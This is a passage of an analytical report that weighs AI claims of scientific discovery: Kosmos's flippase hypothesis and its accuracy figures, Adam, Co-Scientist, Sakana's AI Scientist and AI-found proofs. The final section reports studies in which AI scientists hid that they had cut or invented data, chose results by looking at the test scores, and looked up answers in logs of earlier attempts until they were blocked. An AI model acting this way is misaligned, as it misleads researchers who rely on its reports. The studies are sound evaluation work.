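### Flippase genes in ageing neurons

The discovery that Edison presented as entirely new concerns the entorhinal cortex, where tau first appears in Alzheimer's disease. Kosmos received gene-activity data from the brains of mice aged 6 to 28 months and had to explain why neurons in this region are more vulnerable than similar neurons elsewhere in the cortex.

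Kosmos first found that the gene *Atp10a* was more active in the vulnerable neurons. The gene makes a flippase, a protein that moves certain fats to the inner side of the cell membrane. The gene's activity fell with age, so Kosmos checked whether other flippase genes made up for the loss. Nine of them had also become less active. One of the fats that flippases keep inside, phosphatidylserine, acts as an "eat me" signal when it reaches the outside of a cell. In the same brains, the immune cells that respond to this signal had more active genes for swallowing other cells. Kosmos proposed that ageing neurons lose their flippases, display the signal and are eaten by these immune cells.

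This is the most interesting of the seven, because Kosmos tested one explanation, found it wrong and used the result to reach a better one. The pattern also appeared in data Kosmos had not analyzed. Edison's data-analysis agent supported the claim in all five attempts on a second mouse dataset, though the changes were smaller, and in four of five on data from people with Alzheimer's. In the human data, flippase activity fell in the entorhinal cortex but not in a region the disease reaches later, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

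However, the researchers told the agent the claim before asking it to check, and its five attempts were not independent because the same agent made them all. All the evidence also concerns gene activity. Nobody had yet shown that the fat reaches the outside of these neurons or that immune cells eat the neurons because of it.

Mitchener and colleagues describe the mechanism as one "not previously identified by human researchers". Their evidence is that the team that collected the data had missed it. This gives the claim some support, since the team specialises in this question, but another group could still have proposed the idea. Biologists already knew that the signal leads to the removal of cells and synapses in the brain, so the new part is the link to flippases and to this region.

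Rodriques and Hinks said in November 2025 that they were testing the flippase finding and others in the laboratory. Edison has since published *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) and a July 2026 overview of its research. Neither contains a laboratory result for flippases or SOD2.

### How often Kosmos is right

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and asked specialists whether each was supported or refuted. The specialists had to redo the analysis or search the literature themselves, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had relied on, which kept them from simply following its reasoning.

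Overall, 79.4 per cent of the statements held up. The figure was 85.5 per cent for data analysis (47 of 55), 82.1 per cent for statements from the literature (23 of 28) and only 57.9 per cent for interpretation, where Kosmos combined the two (11 of 19). Because there were only 19 interpretive statements, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 per cent.

Rodriques and Hinks wrote that 79.4 per cent of Kosmos's "conclusions" were accurate, but most of the 102 statements were not conclusions in the ordinary sense. A discovery depends mostly on interpretation, so the lower figure for interpretation is more relevant. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos does badly at interpretation because it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They add that it tends to overstate its claims, and that the test did not measure whether its analyses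 were worth doing.

### Six months of work in a day

Edison claimed that one Kosmos run does about six months of a scientist's work. The figure came from seven scientists who had supplied objectives and received the results. Edison asked them how long they would have needed to reach the same findings, and their estimates for 20-cycle runs averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49.

Mitchener and colleagues made a second estimate by counting tasks. They allowed 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for a data analysis, in a working month of 174 hours:

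(1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2) / 174 = 707 / 174 ≈ 4.1 months

Neither figure measures time saved. The first is a guess about work that nobody did. The second counts effort regardless of results, so a run that read 1,500 irrelevant papers would score as high as one that read 1,500 useful ones, even though a good scientist would probably skip most of the irrelevant ones. Both figures also leave out the time people spend preparing the data and checking the results, which Mitchener and colleagues themselves call "time-intensive".

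Rodriques and Hinks acknowledged some of this, saying that the six-month figure had shocked them and that human estimates of time saved are "intrinsically suspect". In defence of the figure, they pointed out that each of the three reproduced findings had originally taken people about four months, though they did not know how much of that time the scientists had spent on the finding. This is their best argument because it is based on work that people actually did, but it covers only three cases that Edison had picked.

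They also reported a "scaling law", in which the estimated human time rises in a straight line with the number of cycles. The estimate roughly doubled as the number of cycles quadrupled from 5 to 20. A straight line through those two points would put the estimate at about two months of work before the first cycle. Rodriques and Hinks doubted that the trend would last, because longer runs are more likely to go down "a rabbit hole". The Alzheimer's run, in which the researchers preferred cycle 8 to cycle 35, is consistent with that concern.

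### An outside test in radiation biology

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), neither of whom works for Edison, tested three Kosmos hypotheses about how cells and patients respond to radiation. For each hypothesis, they built a null model, which shows what results to expect by chance. To test a hypothesis that certain genes predicted an outcome, they drew thousands of random genes, or random sets of the same size, from the same data and counted how many predicted it equally well.

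The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a gene that helps prevent cancer. The correlation was −0.40, in the wrong direction, and 75.6 per cent of random gene sets gave one at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat called the hypothesis refuted, which slightly overstates the result because they had only four cell lines. Four items in random order give a rank correlation at least that strong, in one direction or the other, 75 per cent of the time, so the data could hardly have settled the question. Kosmos was still wrong to present the hypothesis as a discovery.

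The second hypothesis named two genes that would predict how breast cancer cells respond, and Nusrat and Nusrat tested it on 16 cell lines. One gene, *OGT*, did no better than chance, since 34.1 per cent of random genes matched it. The other, *CDO1*, had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.39 per cent of random genes matched. They counted this as a well-supported discovery, but it is a discovery only in a loose sense, because they tested the gene on the same data in which Kosmos had found it. A gene picked for its strong correlation will look unusual in the data used to pick it. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledged that the hypotheses needed testing on new data or in experiments.

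The third was a set of 12 genes meant to predict whether prostate cancer would return after radiotherapy. In 248 patients, it correctly predicted which of two patients would relapse first 61.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Only 1.7 per cent of random gene sets did as well, but 37 per cent matched it on another measure, the size of the difference in risk. Nusrat and Nusrat judged the result plausible but uncertain, and suspected that the genes mostly reflected how fast the tumour cells divide, as many other sets of genes would.

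Three hypotheses are too few to estimate a success rate, but the results are consistent with Edison's finding that Kosmos is weakest at interpretation. The explanation for the failed p53 hypothesis was as fluent as those for the other two.

### Ten thousand findings

The biography of Rodriques on the Milken Institute's website gives a figure of more than 10,000 novel findings but does not explain what counts as a finding or who checked them. An average Kosmos report contains three or four discovery narratives with about 25 claims each. Reaching 10,000 findings would take about 100 to 130 reports if every claim counts, or about 2,500 to 3,300 if only a whole narrative counts.

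Mitchener and colleagues wrote that "there exists no automated method to reliably evaluate" whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant, so people would have had to check the 10,000 findings themselves. At an hour each, which is optimistic for a search of prior work, checking them would take one specialist almost five years. Edison may have an unpublished method of counting, but until it publishes one, the number is better read as a count of outputs than of discoveries.

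In December 2025, Rodriques and White (2025) promised in *We Raised $70M to Accelerate Science* that Kosmos would soon fetch its own data and take direction during a run, and told readers to expect "exponentially increasing rates of scientific discoveries". By May 2026 Edison had replaced the original system, which it now called "Legacy Kosmos", with an agent that discusses the approach with the scientist and responds to feedback as it works. This should help keep the agent from pursuing unproductive lines of inquiry, but it will make credit harder to assign, because the scientist now steers throughout. The 79.4 per cent figure applies to the old system. In July, Edison still wanted to understand how to measure AI scientists and what mistakes they make, according to *Announcing Edison Advances* (White, Skarlinski and Hinks, 2026).

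## How other claims of discovery by AI compare

### Adam, a robot that ran its own experiments

People carried out Robin's experiments, and Kosmos worked on data that people had already gathered. By 2009 Adam, a robot at Aberystwyth University in Wales, was forming hypotheses and testing them itself, though on a much narrower problem. It consisted of laboratory instruments with three robotic arms and software containing a model of yeast metabolism. Its designers intended people to supply only yeast strains and materials.

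Biologists knew that yeast contains certain enzymes, but not which genes make them. Adam looked up the genes that make the same enzymes in other organisms, searched the yeast genome for similar ones, and treated each match as a hypothesis. To test a hypothesis, Adam grew a yeast strain that lacked the gene, with and without nutrients that the model predicted would matter, and compared its growth with that of normal yeast.

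*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that the robot scientist Adam formed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the 20. People repeated the work by hand for three of the 12 and found published evidence for six others. That evidence makes those six hypotheses more believable but less novel, since part of the answer was already in the literature.

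Adam also wrongly concluded, from tests with 11 nutrients, that a certain gene makes the enzyme glutaminase. The gene makes part of an enzyme that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model left out that kind of regulation, so repeating the experiment would not have exposed the mistake. People had written the procedure that produced the hypotheses, so Adam's share of the credit is for applying it and doing the tests.

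### Google's Co-Scientist

*Nature* published the paper on Google's Co-Scientist alongside the one on Robin in May 2026. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament of simulated debates. The researchers tried the system on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer.

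Oncologists chose five drugs from Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked candidates, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. The most potent, binimetinib, is approved for melanoma. A previous trial had given it to leukaemia patients whose disease had resisted treatment, with limited benefit. Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier in the illness.

Gottweis and colleagues then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Specialists picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It halved growth in one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, while non-leukaemia cells needed 180, an 18-fold gap that could in principle leave room for a safe dose. The other three leukaemia lines needed 144, 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to work on the last two would affect the non-leukaemia cells first. Gottweis and colleagues say that tests on cell lines are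 no substitute for animal studies and trials.

Co-Scientist did better than a human expert at choosing drugs to test for liver scarring. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford chose two drugs to test on human liver cells and Co-Scientist chose three. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's did. Few studies make such a comparison, but this one is tiny. If exactly two of the five drugs worked, both would be among Co-Scientist's three by chance 30% of the time. In a blinded comparison on 11 research problems, specialists gave Co-Scientist an average rank of 2.36 among four AI systems, where 1 is best and random ranking would give 2.5.

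The best-known case concerns antibiotic resistance. Some pieces of DNA that carry resistance genes travel between bacteria in a virus-like shell, but the shell lacks the tail it needs to inject the DNA. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London spent years working out how these pieces of DNA reach so many species, and found that they take tails from different viruses, each suited to different bacteria. Before the group published this, Penadés asked Google's Co-Scientist the same question, and after two days it ranked the same explanation first. He emailed Google to ask whether the company had access to his computer, which it did not.

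Co-Scientist discovered nothing new to science here, because people already had the answer. The researchers chose the question because that answer was known but unpublished. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that confirming an AI's hypothesis can take decades, while an unpublished result provides the confirmation at once.

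Some critics objected, with some justification, that Penadés's group had already published closely related work and that Co-Scientist had been given it. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the system received the group's research question, introduction and list of references. *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I*, a microbial ecology blog post, explains that the group also already knew that these elements take tails from a helper virus in the same cell. The remaining step was to propose that they take tails from many viruses. That is much less than "a decade of research in two days" suggests, and most of the decade was spent on experiments that Co-Scientist did not do.

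Penadés and his colleagues have a partial reply. They gave the same material to seven other AI systems, and none suggested anything about tails, so the answer wasn't simply there to copy. However, Co-Scientist ran for days and the others for minutes, and their failure doesn't show how hard the step would have been for a specialist. Penadés also said that Co-Scientist's four other suggestions all made sense, and that his group had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. That suggestion is a better test of discovery, because nobody knew the answer when the system proposed it.

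Maria Liakata, a computer scientist who helped develop Adam, told Horizons that the Google study was more of a showcase than a full technical account. She said scientists could not readily repeat it because it needed so much computing power that they would have to work with Google.

Google's wording is more modest than FutureHouse's. The *Nature* abstract says that Co-Scientist "helped to identify" the leukaemia drugs, and Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) calls the system "a partner in research, not a replacement" for expertise. FutureHouse's abstract says that Robin "autonomously" discovered and validated its candidates. The systems differ less than these descriptions suggest, and Robin arguably did more. FutureHouse tested the drugs at the top of Robin's own ranking, whereas oncologists chose from Co-Scientist's ranking, and Robin's agent also analysed the results. FutureHouse could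 fairly claim somewhat more than Google did, but not autonomy, since people ran the experiments in both cases. Google is not always so careful, either. One caption calls KIRA6 "completely novel" for this leukaemia, although Co-Scientist's own review rated the idea's novelty as moderate because others had already explored the drug's target.

### Sakana's AI Scientist and peer review

The Tokyo company Sakana AI built the AI Scientist, a system that does machine-learning research on a computer, without a laboratory, and writes the paper. When *Nature* published the work in March 2026, Jeff Clune, one of its lead authors, called it "the dawn of a new chapter in human history" in UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*.

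The main evidence was that a paper written entirely by the system had passed peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. The university's announcement mentions one paper, but the researchers had submitted three, and reviewers rejected the other two. *AI researchers are coming* (Sachs, 2026) reports that the workshop also received 40 papers by people and that about 70 per cent of all submissions were accepted. At that rate, the chance that at least one of three ordinary papers would be accepted is about 97 per cent (1 − 0.3³). The test was fair, because the reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. But the standard was low, because workshops accept work that the main conference would reject. Jakob Macke, a machine-learning professor, said that not all scientists would count the accepted paper as peer-reviewed.

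Even at a stricter venue, acceptance would show only that a few specialists had read the paper and thought it clear, plausible and interesting enough to present. Reviewers rarely rerun the code, and they can miss prior work. Sakana's team also built an automated reviewer that predicts whether a conference will accept a paper, which measures how closely the paper resembles accepted ones. Neither acceptance nor a predicted acceptance shows whether the paper's result is true or new, and the announcement does not mention the result. The developers have automated the writing of an acceptable paper, which supports a claim about credit, but they have not shown that the paper contains a discovery.

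### Proofs in mathematics and computer science

Late in 2026, AI systems began to settle famous open problems in mathematics faster than specialists could follow. One was the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. It concerns polynomials that take *n* bits, each 0 or 1, and return a number between 0 and 1. A bit's influence measures how much the result changes, on average, when that bit flips. The conjecture is that if a polynomial *p* of degree *d* varies by a fixed amount overall, at least one bit has a substantial influence, however many bits there are:

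max Inf(*p*) ≥ 1 / poly(*d*)

Here poly(*d*) is some fixed polynomial in *d*. The conjecture matters for quantum computing because the probability that a quantum computer outputs "yes" is a polynomial of this kind, and its degree is at most twice the number of times the computer reads its input. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, put its value into the polynomial and repeat. Each reading removes some of the variation, until the polynomial is nearly constant and the ordinary computer can estimate the quantum computer's output. The conjecture therefore implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot solve a problem with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary computer. It can still have a huge advantage on inputs with a special pattern, such as the one that quantum computers exploit to factor large numbers.

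A research system built by the company Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Physical Superintelligence, 2026) includes a complete version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This is a much stricter test than a specialist's reading. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) recalls blogging in 2019 about a human attempt at the conjecture that turned out to be wrong.

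Once Lean accepts a proof, people need only check that the formal statement matches what they meant, which is far easier than checking the argument. The theorem then holds for every case it covers. Experiments in biology cannot give that assurance because they sample a few cases under particular conditions. The ripasudil result, for example, covers only cells in a dish, and researchers would need clinical trials to find out whether the drug helps patients.

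Novelty is also easier to judge for a published conjecture. Aaronson and Ambainis had published the exact question, other researchers had proved special cases, and none of them knew of a full solution. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) names four of those researchers, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who are preparing a shorter account of the AI's proof. Nobody had published a list of diseases for which a ROCK inhibitor had yet to be proposed, so FutureHouse had to search the literature for an earlier proposal that might not exist. The advantage is smaller for obscure problems, which can stay on a list of open questions after somebody has solved them. A proof that is new as a whole may also be built from known techniques.

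Some of these results were surprising as well as new. The number of steps needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers grows roughly as *n* to the power ω, and computer scientists had been trying to find ω since the late 1960s. Many were extremely confident that ω was 2, according to Aaronson (2026) in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. In November OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4. Aaronson had not expected any proof that ω exceeds 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the field's most famous problem. This proof comes closer to a "move 37" than anything FutureHouse has announced.

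Credit is the hardest of the three questions in mathematics too. People posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, worked out why it matters and built the research system that proved it. Lean can check that the proof is correct, but it can't show who or what thought of it. According to InternetUA, the system had a complete proof on the third day and then improved it twice. Aaronson also credits the solution to AI, but the account of how the system found it comes from Physical Superintelligence, which benefits from the system's reputation.

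| Claim | Credit | Novelty | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, yeast genes | Robot formed and tested hypotheses by a procedure people wrote | Partly new; literature supported six of the findings | Robot's tests, three repeated by hand; one conclusion wrong |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs | AI proposed; oncologists chose | KIRA6 new for this leukaemia, its target not | Cells in a dish |
| Co-Scientist, antibiotic resistance | AI proposed, from the group's own background material | None, since people already had the answer | The group's experiments |
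| Sakana's AI Scientist | AI did the research and wrote the paper | Not established | Workshop peer review |
| Aaronson-Ambainis proof | AI found the proof; people posed the problem | Clear | Complete check in Lean |

### Two tests of AI scientists

A discovery announcement usually presents a system's best work. Two studies from 2026 looked at how AI scientists behave over many attempts.

*The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tested Agent Laboratory and version 2 of Sakana's AI Scientist, two open-source systems for machine-learning research. The researchers invented a puzzle that the models could not have seen in training. In it, a hidden rule accepts or rejects a string of coloured shapes. A rule might accept only strings with exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The systems had to develop a method for learning such rules, test it and write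 up the results.

When Agent Laboratory had to choose four of 20 datasets to test its method on, more than 80 per cent of its choices were the first four on the list. Sakana's system chose evenly until it was given the best existing score for each dataset, then favoured the easy ones. Luo and colleagues found no clear sign that either system had trained on the test data. But both often used only part of the data, or made up new data, without reporting this in the papers they wrote.

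The most serious fault was in how the systems chose which results to report. A researcher should choose between methods without looking at the final test scores, because the highest score may be partly due to luck. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished candidates. Agent Laboratory chose the one that had done best before the final test 78.5 per cent of the time, but this fell to 43.5 per cent when the researchers reversed only the test scores. With the scores reversed, Sakana's system chose the worst candidate nearly half the time. Both systems had been built to take the test scores into account.

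These faults were almost impossible to detect from the finished papers alone. A language model checking for them was right in 53.7 per cent of cases when it had only the paper, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It was right in 81.5 per cent when it also had the code and the full record of the work. Luo and colleagues had planted some of the faults themselves, so the figures may differ for faults that arise naturally.

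The other test came from ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) built a simple AI scientist called Albert and ran it on several GPT and Gemini models. They put it in five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, physics, ecology, genetics, and cause and effect. Each world had about five laws unlike those on Earth, so Albert could not recall them from textbooks. It had up to 24 hours to work them out by experiment.

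With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five laws in the chemistry world and all but one in the cause-and-effect world. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found all the cause-and-effect laws but only two of the chemistry laws. In each of the other three worlds, both models missed at least two of the five laws, and there were some laws that no model found. The scoring was generous, because Rowstron and Chadha took the best of three runs and did not penalise invented laws. But scores had risen sharply in the six months before the test, so these failure rates will soon be out of date. In early runs, some agents looked for the answers in records of previous attempts until the researchers blocked access.

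Neither study tested Robin or Kosmos, and their failure rates do not apply to either system. Luo and colleagues urge caution about applying their results to other systems and fields, and note that Robin, unlike the systems they tested, does not write papers. ARIA's worlds were designed to make prior knowledge useless, while Robin's main strength is connecting things it has read. Kosmos is closer to Albert because it has to find patterns for itself, but it cannot run a new experiment when two explanations fit the data.

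The finding about records is more relevant to FutureHouse and Edison. A Kosmos report links to code and papers, which gives a checker much of what Luo and colleagues recommend. But those links cover a single run, not the runs that Edison passed over when it chose its seven discoveries. Results can mislead in much the same way whether people or software pick the most impressive of many runs. Researchers could also adapt ARIA's method to Kosmos by planting known patterns in an invented dataset, running Kosmos on it many times, and counting the planted patterns it finds and the false ones it reports.
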